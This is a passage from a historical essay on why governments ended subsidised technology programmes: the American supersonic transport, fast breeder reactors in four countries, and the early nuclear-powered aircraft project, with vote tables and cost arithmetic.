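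On 23 September 1969 Nixon announced that he would continue the programme, because he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport. By then the programme had arguably met all of Kennedy's conditions for stopping. The White House tried to keep both reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss of Wisconsin forced the release of the committee's papers that autumn, but the Garwin report stayed secret until long after the debate ended.

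Lee DuBridge, the science adviser who helped persuade Nixon to give up germ weapons, sat on the committee. In March 1969 he wrote that the government should not subsidise an aircraft with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance." A year later he endorsed the president's decision and explained to a congressman, "I am a soldier." Other members of the committee told Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, the programme's most persistent critic, that they had not substantially changed their minds.

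Although the Garwin report had been withheld, congressional committees invited Garwin to testify in 1970, and he described how the FAA had relaxed the specification each time Boeing missed it. He calculated that one SST would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. He put the SST at 125 decibels and a jumbo jet that met the noise standard at 108. Decibels are logarithmic, so a difference of 17 means about 50 times the sound power.

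### How the opposition widened

Organised opposition to the SST began over its sonic boom. In 1967 William Shurcliff, who helped run an electron accelerator at Harvard and MIT, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom with the biologist John Edsall. Shurcliff ran the league from home in the evenings and at weekends. It grew to about 4,000 members, and his handbook on the SST sold more than 100,000 copies. Suisman argues in *The Great Boomdoggle* that the boom was the key to the opponents' eventual victory.

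That is probably right about how the movement started, but in 1969 the administration conceded that the SST would not fly supersonically over the United States. The concession did not end the opposition, and it hurt the aircraft's finances. Chatham and Huddle (1971), in *The Supersonic Transport*, a Library of Congress study with the same title as the case history, noted that the aircraft would lose part of its economic advantage if it flew supersonically only over oceans. Senator Hugh Scott of Pennsylvania, the Republican leader during the debate, later said much the same about the environmental concessions in general. In the terms of the first section, the sponsor reduced the harm H by giving up some of the value V.

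Opponents then began to organise the economic case against the SST. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked on SST matters at the Department of Transportation, brought the opposing groups together in 1970 as the Coalition Against the SST. The coalition helped to get statements against the programme from 15 prominent economists, including Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith, who rarely agreed. When the Department sent members of Congress a map of the subcontracts each state could expect, the economist George Eads drew another showing that nearly every state would pay more in taxes than it received.

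The programme's director, Magruder (1971), answered the economic objections in a February speech, saying that an SST would be twice as productive as a Boeing 747. The Department of Transportation calculated this by multiplying seats by cruising speed. An SST with 298 seats at 1,800 miles per hour offers about 536,000 seat-miles an hour, while a 747 with 400 seats at roughly 600 miles per hour offers 240,000. But a faster aircraft takes just as long to load, refuel and taxi, and the SST could carry hardly any cargo. Moss testified that it would also burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a 747. The 747 was a good substitute for anyone who did not mind a longer flight.

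Jobs were the supporters' best argument, and a collapse in aerospace employment made it stronger. *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history of how that later programme began, reports that the number of scientists and engineers in the industry fell from 235,000 in 1968 to 145,000 in 1972. Magruder said that one in five workers in Seattle, Boeing's home, was reportedly looking for a job. If promotion pessimists are right, this should have made the supersonic transport very hard to stop.

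### What was known about the stratosphere

In May 1970 Russell Train, the chairman of Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, warned Congress of a new risk from the SST's exhaust. The plane would fly at 60,000 to 70,000 feet, in the stratosphere, where air mixes so little vertically that exhaust can stay for years. Train said that 500 SSTs and Concordes might eventually raise the water content of that layer by 50 to 100%. The added water could warm the earth's surface or form clouds that blocked the sun, and it might also destroy some of the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light.

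Train presented these as possibilities that needed research before any country flew SSTs in large numbers. He mentioned nitrogen oxides only as one of several exhaust products. A few years later, the case history *The Supersonic Transport* said that nitrogen oxides might be a much more serious problem than people had thought, and water vapour perhaps a less serious one. Chatham and Huddle's study, revised in spring 1971, covers water vapour, ozone and skin cancer at length but has no section on nitrogen oxides.

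Congress voted on a hazard that scientists had raised but not established, and the explanation that most worried them at the time was probably wrong. Magruder's predecessors had had the sonic boom measured, but nobody had measured what a fleet would do to the stratosphere. In *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, Bell (1974) doubts that two prototypes with 100 hours of test flights could have settled the question.

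### The votes

Congress approved the SST easily until 1969. Its main sponsors in the Senate were Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson of Washington, Boeing's home state. Their committee posts let them reward friends and punish opponents. After Proxmire won only 19 votes against the programme in 1967, Magnuson boasted that he could have had half of those too if he had needed them.

The margin vanished within a few months of the last easy vote, in December 1969.

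| Date | Vote | For the SST | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1970 | House approves the money | 176 | 172 |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate removes the money | 41 | 52 |
| 18 March 1971 | House removes the money | 203 | 217 |
| 18 March 1971 | House confirms this in a roll call | 204 | 215 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate refuses to restore the money | 46 | 51 |
| May 1971 | Senate rejects a House attempt at revival | 37 | 58 |

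The programme survived the Senate's refusal in December because the House still wanted it. The two houses compromised by funding the SST until the end of March 1971 and promising a separate vote before then. This suited the opponents, because the SST would no longer be part of a larger transport bill that members wanted to pass for other reasons, and its money would run out if Congress did nothing. Continued funding needed a majority in both houses, so opponents had to win in only one. Nixon could not save the programme with a veto, because a veto could not provide money that Congress had declined to approve.

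A change in procedure also helped the SST's opponents. The House had previously decided amendments by having members file past tellers, who counted them without recording names, so a member could help the SST while claiming to oppose it or to be neutral. Under a 1970 reform, the House recorded every voter's name in the March vote. Many more members also took part than in the previous May. Support rose by 27 votes and opposition by 45.

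Nixon personally lobbied senators for the aircraft. Time's *How the SST Died* reports that he telephoned John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky, called five other senators to the White House, and wrote to Margaret Chase Smith of Maine that he was "pleased" to save a naval shipyard on her state's border. Smith showed the letter to reporters. The first surprise in the roll call came when Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, a friend of Jackson's who had voted for the aircraft before, voted against it. He said his mail had run heavily against the aircraft, and friends thought his wife's concern about the environment had influenced him.

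An aide to Magnuson later said that the usual methods, trading votes and pressuring colleagues, failed because they work when an issue is small but not when the whole country is watching. The SST had been an issue in the 1970 elections, and senators who had supported it had to explain their support to voters.

In May the House tried again to save the programme, voting to redirect $85 million in a bill from closing it down to continuing development. The Senate refused a week later, and the House gave way. Congress never banned supersonic airliners, so Boeing was free to continue with its own money. Unsurprisingly, it did not, as the aircraft had needed public money from the beginning. Britain and France continued with the Concorde.

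### What members of Congress said afterwards

Three years after the votes, John Bell, a history student at Montana State University, asked members of Congress why they had voted as they did. He classified them by their recorded votes and sent a ten-question questionnaire to 395: every senator who had taken part in at least two of three chosen votes, every House member who had changed sides, and a sample of House members who had not. When few replied, he sent a three-question version. He received 134 replies, of which 114 contained enough information to assess the member's position.

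| Position on the SST | Senate: sent | Senate: usable | House: sent | House: usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always for | 38 | 18 | 125 | 30 |
| Always against | 31 | 16 | 118 | 25 |
| Switched to against | 19 | 10 | 32 | 9 |
| Switched to for | 1 | 1 | 31 | 5 |

Among the members who never changed their minds, supporters cited jobs and trade and called the aircraft the next logical step in aviation, while most opponents gave the environment as a main reason. Both groups tended to credit the environmental movement with the defeat.

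Those who switched to opposition mostly gave different reasons. Many still liked the idea of an SST, but thought it cost too much or wanted the government to pay for ordinary transport first. Representative Patrick Caffery of Louisiana said it was "too much money for something we didn't need." Senator Len Jordan of Idaho objected that the cost would far exceed Kennedy's limit of $750 million. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, thought the war in Vietnam was already straining the country's resources. Bell names eight senators who switched. Three, Birch Bayh, Clifford Hansen and Richard Schweiker, mentioned the environment, always together with cost or priorities. The other five cited only money or priorities.

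Several of those who switched the other way made the sunk-cost argument. Representative William Whitehurst of Virginia thought it foolish to stop when the government had gone four-fifths of the way. Senator Milton Young of North Dakota, who had supported the program throughout, said the government had gone two-thirds of the way and had already spent more than $800 million. On these figures, finishing the prototypes would have cost roughly another $200 million to $400 million, not counting the cost of going into production.

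Bell points out a further difficulty in the supporters' case. They asked Congress to fund only prototypes, so that it could still stop if the tests went badly, but they also promised that royalties on aircraft sales would repay the government. The more willing they were to stop after the tests, the less the government could count on repayment, since royalties depended on sales.

The survey has weaknesses. Only 19 of the 51 members who switched to opposition gave usable answers, and they were recalling votes from three years earlier. By 1974 an energy crisis had made an aircraft that burned so much fuel look worse, and members may have preferred to remember acting out of concern for taxpayers rather than under pressure from campaigners. But Bell also checked the Congressional Record and found that the members who had switched and ignored his questionnaire, but had spoken in the debates, had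 all given economic reasons at the time.

### Which doubts decided it

Bell concludes that neither the economic nor the environmental opponents could have won alone. The narrow margins support this, since three senators changing sides would have reversed the vote of 24 March. Even the editor of the Sierra Club's bulletin thought that economics and a wish to reorder priorities had mattered most, but that the SST would have survived without the environmental campaign.

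The timing of the votes supports the same conclusion. The committee's damning papers on the SST's economics were public before the Senate voted in December 1969, yet only 22 senators voted to stop the program. A year later 52 did. The economic case against the aircraft had not become much stronger, but the first Earth Day, the coalition's campaign and an election had turned an obscure subsidy into a national argument. The budget was also tighter and the economy weaker, so the campaign was not the only cause. Still, it seems likely that environmental doubts forced Congress to examine the SST properly, and that most of the members who then changed sides did so because they thought it was a bad use of money.

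Few of them needed to believe that the aircraft would damage the stratosphere. Senator William Spong of Virginia, who had opposed it throughout, did not claim to know whether it would. He told Bell that where the arguments were inconclusive, he had resolved to lean towards the environmentalists until someone proved them wrong. That rule was easier to follow because the country could do without the airliner.

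## A failed economic case: fast breeder reactors

In June 1971, a few weeks after the Senate refused to revive the supersonic transport, Nixon told Congress that his energy programme's highest priority was to complete a demonstration fast breeder reactor by 1980. A fast breeder reactor makes more fissile fuel (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) than it consumes. The United States never finished the plant. Germany finished a breeder at Kalkar but never ran it. In 1998 France gave up the largest breeder ever built, and in 2016 Japan abandoned one that had hardly run since a fire in 1995. In all four countries the economic case had failed long before the sponsor gave up, so that failure alone cannot explain the timing.

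### How breeding works

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and 0.7% uranium-235, which can. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which run on uranium enriched to 4 or 5% uranium-235. Ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. Some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, but not enough to replace the fuel the reactor uses.

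A breeder turns much more of the uranium-238 into fuel:

1. A fast neutron splits an atom of plutonium-239 in the core. This releases heat and more new neutrons than any other combination of fuel and neutron speed.
2. One of the new neutrons splits another plutonium atom, which keeps the chain reaction going.
3. Spare neutrons enter uranium-238 in the core or in a surrounding "blanket" of uranium. An atom that absorbs one becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239.
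4. Operators remove the used fuel and the blanket, separate the plutonium chemically (this is called reprocessing) and make new fuel from it.

A fast reactor is a breeder if it makes more plutonium than it uses. According to *Fast Neutron Reactors*, an industry guide from the World Nuclear Association, fast reactors can get about 60 times as much energy from the same uranium as ordinary reactors.

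Water would slow the neutrons, so demonstration breeders have used liquid sodium as coolant. Sodium works at low pressure, which makes a broken pipe less dangerous than in a light-water reactor. But it burns in air, reacts violently with water and becomes radioactive in the core, so designers add a second sodium circuit between the core and the steam generators. The extra equipment raises construction costs, and draining and cleaning a reactor before repairs can take months or years. *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010), a history written mostly by critics of the technology, quotes Admiral Hyman Rickover, who tried a sodium-cooled reactor in a submarine and in 1956 called such reactors "expensive to build, complex to operate."

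### The shortage that planners expected

The idea of breeding dates from the American atomic bomb project. In 1944 its physicists were not sure there was enough uranium for a significant number of bombs, let alone for power stations. *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski, 2019) quotes a riddle later used to advertise breeders by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran American nuclear development after the war. Johnny has three truckloads of plutonium and uses all three to power New York for a year, after which he has four.

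The argument also relied on high demand for nuclear power. In 1974 the AEC forecast that the United States would have about 2,000 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2008, but it had about 100. 2,000 GW would have produced about four times the electricity Americans used that year (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, *Fast Reactor Development in the United States*, 2009).

The AEC also believed that American uranium could support somewhat less than 1,000 GW of light-water reactors, so utilities would need breeders if they were going to build 2,000 GW. Since they built only about a tenth of what the AEC thought the uranium could support, the country would have had little need for breeders even if the AEC had been right about the uranium. But its estimate was too pessimistic. By 2007 the world's known uranium recoverable for less than $130 a kilogram came to about 5.5 million tonnes, enough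 for 82 years at that year's rate of use.

French officials made the same mistake. In 1976 André Giraud, the head of France's Atomic Energy Commission, predicted 540 commercial breeders worldwide by 2000.

### The break-even price of uranium

A breeder costs more to build than a light-water reactor but needs hardly any freshly mined uranium. It pays for itself only if uranium is so expensive that the saving covers the extra building cost:

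break-even uranium price = yearly charge on the extra capital cost ÷ natural uranium saved per year

Suppose a breeder costs $1,000 more per kilowatt of capacity than a conventional reactor, so a 1 GW plant costs an extra $1 billion. If interest and repayment come to 10% of this a year, the yearly charge is $100 million. If the breeder saves 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year, the break-even uranium price is $500,000 a tonne, or $500 per kilogram.

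These inputs are fairly generous to the breeder. Cochran and colleagues thought few people would still argue that a breeder would cost less than 25% more to build than a light-water reactor, and they converted that 25% to about $1,000 per kilowatt. They estimated that existing reactors need about 180 tonnes of uranium per gigawatt a year, which raises the break-even uranium price to about $556. Demonstration breeders had typically cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as light-water reactors. If a light-water reactor costs $4,000 per kilowatt and a breeder costs double, the break-even price is about $2,200.

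Real uranium prices were far lower, staying below $50 a kilogram in 2006 dollars between 1970 and 2009 except during peaks in the late 1970s and after 2005. Even at $130 a kilogram, uranium adds only about 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, while the breeder's extra capital cost adds about 1.3 cents.

The sum leaves out the cost of enriching uranium, which a breeder running on its own plutonium avoids. That saving is worth roughly 0.25 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $20 million a year for a 1 GW plant, and lowers the break-even price from $556 to about $445 per kilogram. The sum also leaves out what the breeder's owner has to pay for reprocessing and for making plutonium fuel, which is difficult to handle. Matthew Bunn and colleagues included these costs in a calculation that assumed only $200 per kilowatt of extra capital, and got a break-even price of $340 per kilogram. With the same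 extra capital, the simple sum gives about $111. Other omissions are long shutdowns, the harm from an accident or from stolen plutonium, and whatever a government would pay for energy independence.

The light-water reactor was the substitute, in the first section's terms, and cheap uranium made it a very good one. Until late 1975, the AEC avoided this conclusion by assuming that within 15 years breeders would cost no more to build than light-water reactors, which made the breeder look worthwhile at almost any uranium price. In 1977, officials assumed that breeders would always cost 25 to 75% more to build. Cochran and colleagues calculate that breeders would then break even at a uranium price of $450 to $1,350 per kilogram.

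In 1977, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Carter* reported that the need for breeders depended almost entirely on assumptions about uranium supply and electricity demand. The country needed the breeder programme if it had 1.8 million tons of uranium, but could wait until about 2010 if it had 3.7 million tons and demand grew slowly. Both cases assumed about 400 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, roughly four times what the country turned out to have. The programme's economic failure was easier to foresee by 1982, when *Perils of Clinch River*, in Science, reported estimates that breeders would break even at uranium oxide prices of $120 to $280 per pound. The official price forecast for 1995 was $48. The World Nuclear Association, which favours fast reactors, agrees that by the 1980s they were clearly not going to compete with light-water reactors for some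 time.

The four programmes nevertheless ended at very different times and stages.

| Reactor | Electrical capacity | Condition when abandoned | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinch River, United States | 350 MW | Mostly designed, with many components ready, but unbuilt | Congress, 1983 |
| Kalkar, Germany | About 300 MW | Complete, but never started | Federal research minister, 1991, after a state withheld the licence |
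| Superphénix, France | 1,240 MW | Had produced power on and off from 1986 to 1996 | The government, 1998 |
| Monju, Japan | 280 MW | Had run only briefly | The government, 2016 |

### Clinch River

Nixon had doubts about the demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, from the start. A former adviser told Sokolski that Nixon had asked the AEC's chairman whether the breeder was another supersonic transport. The chairman said it certainly was not, and Nixon replied that they were going ahead anyway.

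The first serious threat to the project was nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Plutonium in spent fuel is hard to steal because the waste around it is intensely radioactive. Breeders depend on reprocessing, which removes that protection. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium it had separated for its own breeder programme. In 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and suspended Clinch River's licensing.

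Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski, had told him in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* that halting the project was by far the most potent way to show other countries that the United States took proliferation seriously, and that it would not require "any concrete sacrifice in our domestic energy situation." Carter was probably sincere about the danger of proliferation, but his advisers also thought the country could do without what he was giving up.

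Carter could not end the project alone. GAO (1977), Congress's auditor, doubted that he had the legal authority to curtail it, and in September 1977 the House voted 246 to 162 against ending it. In November he vetoed a bill that authorised more money. In his veto message, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Veto—S. 1811* (1977), he called the plant obsolete, uneconomic and a threat to his proliferation policy. Congress found another way to give Clinch River $150 million for 1978, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Breeder Politics*. In *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*, Carter complained that the government had to spend $15 million a month on a project he considered unnecessary. Ronald Reagan restarted the licensing in 1981, so the president no longer opposed the project on proliferation grounds.

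Meanwhile the cost kept rising. The AEC's estimate was $699 million in 1972 and $1.7 billion in 1974, so much of the increase came before Carter caused any delay. By September 1983 the estimate was over $4 billion, of which about $1.7 billion had been spent. Because the utilities had promised a fixed sum, taxpayers would have to pay almost all of the increase. The remaining bill also grew, from $1.4 billion by Carter's estimate in 1977 to $2.6 billion by the Energy Department's in 1982, which weakened the usual argument for finishing a project, that little remains to be paid.

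The Senate kept the project by 48 votes to 46 in 1981 and by 49 to 48 in 1982, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1982). The change after that was mainly in the conservative vote. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River* (1982) called the breeder "the SST of the Eighties", and the foundation joined environmental groups in opposing it. Sokolski, who wrote that paper and then worked for a Republican senator opposed to the project, says he won over the foundation's research director by pointing out that the plant was in Senate majority leader Howard Baker's home state. The foundation's staff, he says, hated Baker. Sokolski may exaggerate his part, but Science reported at the time that conservatives were said to be looking for a way to punish Baker.

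The last attempt to save Clinch River was a plan for private investors to contribute $1 billion, with government guarantees. On 26 October 1983 the Senate rejected it by 56 votes to 40.

Safety played a smaller role. An unnamed Senate aide told Sokolski that several supporters changed their votes after word spread of an Energy Department film in which liquid sodium made concrete explode. This account is second-hand, but if it is true, the danger mattered partly because of cost, since the remedy was a steel lining that would have added hundreds of millions of dollars. Clinch River had survived a president's opposition over proliferation, but it ended when it lost the support of conservatives who thought it a waste of money.

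### Kalkar

Germany's breeder, which Belgium and the Netherlands helped to fund, was blocked by a state government rather than by its builders' progress. *The Fast Breeder SNR 300 in the Ups and Downs*, a history from the Karlsruhe research centre where the project began in 1960, reports that builders completed the plant in 1985. But the Social Democrats who governed North Rhine-Westphalia had decided to give up nuclear energy, and the state would not license the reactor to start. Morgenstern (1987), in *Kalkar Nuclear Power Plant (SNR-300)*, wrote that the plant was technically ready for nuclear commissioning in early summer 1986.

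By then a reactor at Chernobyl had exploded. KuLaDig (2012), a German heritage website, calls this the decisive turning point for Kalkar. It adds that starting the Kalkar reactor would have contaminated the building and ruled out any other use for it, so even a short trial would have been expensive to undo. On 21 March 1991 Heinz Riesenhuber, the federal research minister, ended the project and blamed the state's refusal.

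Germany had spent $2.6 billion on the project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$2.6-Billion Nuclear Energy Plan Shelved*. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Definitief einde Kalkar* puts the cost at 147 billion Belgian francs, more than $4 billion at the time. It also reports that Germany asked its partners to waive claims for compensation, but the Belgian government demanded billions.

Kalkar is the clearest of the four cases of politics stopping a reactor. Nothing had gone wrong at the plant, and most of the money was already spent, so the high building cost was no longer a reason to stop. The weak economic case probably still mattered, because a federal government that wanted to fight the state over Kalkar could not argue that the country needed the plant. Germany's energy use had grown more slowly than planners expected, and its uranium reserves had turned out to be larger.

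### Superphénix

President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing's government decided to build Superphénix in 1976, with Italian and German utilities as partners. Giscard said that with breeders, French uranium would give the country energy reserves comparable to Saudi Arabia's. In 1977 about 50,000 people demonstrated near the site, and one protester died when police used grenades, but the government continued construction.

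By the time Superphénix reached the grid in January 1986, uranium had fallen from $40 to $15 a pound. The reactor then lost years to a sodium leak in a fuel storage tank that engineers could not repair, air that got into the sodium, and legal challenges to its licence. Snow also brought down the roof of the turbine hall. Over its lifetime, the reactor produced less than 7% of the electricity it could have generated at full power.

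Superphénix appears not to have covered its running costs even in 1996, its last and best year of operation, when it produced almost half of its lifetime output. France's Court of Auditors put those costs at 1.7 billion francs a year and valued the electricity at 0.25 francs per kilowatt-hour, which made the 1996 output of about 4 billion kilowatt-hours worth about 1 billion francs. Its defenders could argue that France closed the reactor just as it began to work, but to cover its running costs alone, it would have had to produce nearly two-thirds of its maximum output every year. The head of the company that owned it put the total cost, including future dismantling, at 65 billion francs, or about $14 billion in 2007 dollars.

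Even so, it took an election to close Superphénix. In February 1997 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cancelled its operating permit. That summer the Socialist Lionel Jospin became prime minister in coalition with the Greens, who had put closing the reactor first in their election programme. He announced in June that France would abandon it, and the government confirmed this in February 1998. The Greens determined the timing, but they may have had allies in the state electricity company. Mycle Schneider, who wrote the French chapter of Cochran and colleagues' history and advised the Green environment minister's office, says a senior director of the company asked him to tell the minister that she had a lot of support there.

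Proliferation had little to do with the decision. France already had nuclear weapons and had used Phénix, a smaller breeder, to make plutonium for them.

### Monju

Monju first sustained a chain reaction in 1994. On 8 December 1995 a temperature sensor broke in a sodium pipe, and the leaking sodium caught fire and melted steel structures in the room. Nobody was hurt, and because the sodium came from the secondary circuit, no radioactivity escaped. The operator's attempt to cover up the accident caused a public uproar. Lawsuits over the reactor's licence continued until 2005, when Japan's Supreme Court ruled for the operator.

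Monju restarted in May 2010, but within months a piece of refuelling equipment fell into the reactor vessel. In 2015 the nuclear regulator, created after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, called for a new operator because the existing one had failed to carry out many inspections. The government did not find one, and in December 2016 it decided to dismantle the reactor.

The fire did limited damage, so accidents explain only part of Monju's closure. After the cover-up and the missed inspections, the operator no longer had the trust it needed to run the plant. Cost also mattered. The construction cost had already risen from 400 billion to 590 billion yen, and a restart under the stricter rules that followed Fukushima would have required much more. Proliferation concerns played little part, although Japan already had more than 46 tonnes of separated plutonium by about 2010 and had little need for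 a reactor to breed more.

### Why the programmes lasted so long

Linda Cohen told Michaud that by 1975 none of the original reasons for moving quickly to breeders still held, yet Clinch River continued for another eight years. The distribution of contracts that she describes partly explains why. Vote-trading also protected the project. Sokolski says that most House members had received public works for their districts in exchange for supporting the breeder, and that the rest feared losing a favourite local project if they stopped supporting it.

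The French and Japanese governments also came to have reasons for supporting breeders that did not depend on the price of uranium. Both countries had built up reprocessing industries partly to supply breeders with plutonium, and without breeders it was harder to explain why they should separate plutonium at all. Japan's more immediate problem was that the storage pools at its power stations were filling up with spent fuel. A reprocessing plant could take that fuel, and the promise of breeders made reprocessing look like part of a plan. A 1967 Japanese law had also created an organisation to develop breeders, and towns that hosted nuclear plants came to depend on government payments.

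In 1956 Japanese planners expected commercial breeders in the 1970s. In 2006 they expected them around 2050, so the target had slipped by about 80 years in 50 years. Postponing the target let the government cut the annual budget without having to admit that the forecast was wrong or defend a cancellation.

Advocates could also argue that uranium might become scarce one day, which is a reasonable argument for continuing research but a much weaker one for building a large plant decades early. Cohen thought the United States should have gone back to small-scale work. Instead, Clinch River's rising costs forced cuts in breeder research.

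### The Integral Fast Reactor

Breeder advocates reply that politicians stopped designs that worked. Their best example is the Integral Fast Reactor, which scientists at Argonne, a US government laboratory, developed after Clinch River's defeat. The reactor was to use metal fuel instead of the usual oxide and recycle it on site by passing an electric current through molten salt. The plutonium would stay mixed with other heavy elements, which was supposed to make it less useful for weapons.

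The design built on Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a 20 MW plant in Idaho that ran for 30 years. In 1986 engineers there tested what would happen if the coolant stopped flowing. The nuclear reaction slows as this kind of fuel heats up, and the World Nuclear Association says such reactors shut themselves down. EBR-II's record is good evidence that a sodium-cooled reactor can run reliably and survive some serious failures. That evidence does not cover every accident, because in most fast reactors the reaction speeds up if sodium is lost from the core.

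The Clinton administration cancelled the project and Congress ended its funding in 1994, but kept the recycling research going as a compromise. Critics had objected to the proliferation risk and the cost. A 1992 study for the Departments of Energy and State described several ways to use such a recycling plant to produce fairly pure plutonium. Cochran and colleagues add that the process looked even more expensive than ordinary reprocessing. They cite a later government estimate of about $88,000 per kilogram to treat old fuel, mostly from EBR-II. This was a small batch of unusual fuel, so the estimate is weak evidence of what a commercial plant would cost.

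Politicians ended the Integral Fast Reactor before anyone knew what a full-sized one would cost. The much smaller EBR-II could not settle that question. An article in Los Alamos Science had warned that engineers could not be sure of building a successful 1,000 MW breeder by extrapolating from a 20 MW one. To learn the cost, the government would have had to pay for another large demonstration plant, only a decade after Clinch River and while uranium was still cheap.

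## Overtaken by substitutes: nuclear-powered aircraft and nuclear rockets

Substitutes for the American nuclear-powered aircraft appeared while engineers were still trying to build it, whereas the breeder reactor had a good substitute from the beginning. Work on the aircraft and on the Air Force's ballistic missiles began at about the same time, in 1946. By March 1961, when President Kennedy cancelled the aircraft, the missiles were entering service and no aircraft had flown on nuclear power. Two related programmes lasted longer. Project Pluto, a cruise missile with a nuclear engine, ended in 1964, and Rover, a nuclear rocket programme, ended in 1973.

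### A bomber with unlimited range

A reactor uses so little uranium that a nuclear aircraft could in principle stay in the air for as long as its crew could endure. In 1955 the Air Force asked for a bomber that could leave a base deep inside the United States, reach any target in the world by a roundabout route, and return.

The Air Force had predicted in 1947 that it could demonstrate nuclear flight within five years. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024), a history of the tests in Idaho, reports that physicists including Robert Oppenheimer thought this schedule bordered on lunacy. In 1948 a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, known as the Lexington Project, estimated that the aircraft would take at least 15 years and a billion dollars. The panel judged that some form of nuclear flight was probably achievable, but warned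 that guided missiles might make the bomber obsolete by then and that a crash would leave the site uninhabitable. The Air Force quoted the judgement about feasibility, while scientists and budget officials quoted the warning about crashes.

### Direct and indirect cycles

In an ordinary jet engine, a compressor squeezes incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot air drives a turbine and rushes out of the back. A nuclear jet engine heats the air with a reactor instead. The programme funded two ways of doing this.

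General Electric worked on the direct cycle, in which the engine's air passes through the reactor. This was simple, but air carries heat poorly, so the reactor had to be large to give the air enough hot surface. Pratt & Whitney worked on the indirect cycle, in which liquid metal carries heat from the reactor to a second loop of liquid metal, which heats the air through radiators in the engine. This allowed a smaller reactor, but in late 1959 the AEC, which was responsible for the reactors, noted that nobody had used the chosen coolant in a reactor and that Pratt & Whitney had never built a reactor.

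### The weight of the shield

The size of the reactor mattered because the crew needed protection from it. Each additional layer of shielding cuts the radiation by the same proportion:

dose behind the shield = dose without it × 10^(−x/L)

Here x is the thickness of the shield and L is the thickness that cuts the dose to a tenth. For the gamma rays that reactors emit, L is roughly 5 centimetres of lead.

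For a spherical reactor 2 metres across, cutting gamma radiation by a factor of 10,000 takes four such layers, or 20 centimetres of lead all round, weighing about 35 tonnes. Cutting it by a factor of a million takes 30 centimetres and about 57 tonnes, so reducing the crew's dose another hundredfold adds 22 tonnes. If the reactor is 3 metres across, even the 10,000-fold reduction takes 73 tonnes of lead. These figures exclude the extra material needed to stop neutrons. The designers of the aircraft's hangar estimated that the whole aircraft would weigh at least 600,000 pounds (about 270 tonnes).

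Designers saved weight by dividing the shielding between the reactor and the flight crew, who would sit as far forward as possible. This left the rest of the aircraft exposed, so the programme had to test how tyres, oils, insulation and electronics withstood radiation. Ground crews would have faced a radioactive aircraft after every flight. General Electric planned a shielded vehicle for removing the engines, and had to work out how to get the flight crew out of their shielded cockpit without exposing them to radiation.

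### What the tests showed

General Electric tested its reactors on the ground in Idaho, in a series called the Heat Transfer Reactor Experiments. The first assembly weighed 80 tons, and a locomotive with a shielded cab pulled it to its test pad. Around the start of 1956 it ran a modified jet engine on nuclear heat alone, which nobody had done before. It gave off more gamma radiation than expected, which meant a heavier shield. General Electric then used the reactor to test materials at up to 2,800 degrees Fahrenheit. The third experiment had a layout closer to an aircraft's, and by the end of 1960 it could start two engines without chemical fuel.

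The tests released radioactive material because air became radioactive as it went through the reactor, and fuel elements sometimes ruptured or melted. The AEC's safety staff in Idaho allowed tests only in suitable weather and held General Electric to a tenth of the usual limit on exposure outside the site. The Air Force thought this far too cautious and appealed unsuccessfully.

Convair, an aircraft manufacturer, modified a B-36 bomber to carry a small working reactor and a shielded crew compartment. The aircraft made 47 flights between 1955 and 1957 to measure how well the shielding worked. Ordinary engines powered it, so the flights could not show whether a reactor light enough to fly would produce enough thrust.

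### Fifteen years of changing plans

The programme cost $1,040 million, according to a 1963 GAO audit that is the best record of it. The Air Force paid $518 million, the AEC $508 million and the Navy $14 million. About $17 million went on facilities that hardly anyone used, including an $8 million hangar in Idaho for an aircraft that was never built.

GAO counts eight objectives for the programme between April 1952 and March 1961. In 1953 the National Security Council decided that national security did not require the programme, but the programme survived on unspent money from earlier years. By the end of 1954 it was again working towards a bomber, this time with a supersonic dash near the target. The government cancelled that bomber in December 1956 because the available reactor materials would have made it too heavy and its dash too short.

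Supporters then argued for flying a nuclear-powered aircraft as soon as possible, even if it had no military use. President Eisenhower refused in February 1958, arguing that an early flight would divert effort from a useful aircraft. In July 1959 Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, complained that the programme had spent most of its money on short cuts to early flight and very little on better reactors. He said it was still at least four years from an engine that "can just barely fly."

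The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the programme's main ally in Congress, blamed indecision in the Pentagon instead. Both complaints have merit, since the constant changes wasted money, but steadier management would not have given the aircraft a mission. Charles Wilson, Eisenhower's first Secretary of Defense, remarked that even if everything had gone perfectly, "it still would have been a bum airplane." In June 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the aircraft had considerable potential, but they could not state a military requirement for it or say which weapon it would become.

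### The Soviet bomber that did not exist

Supporters also argued that the United States was in a race with the Soviet Union. In October 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a congressional subcommittee told Eisenhower that the launch made a nuclear aircraft more urgent. The refusal came four months later, in February 1958.

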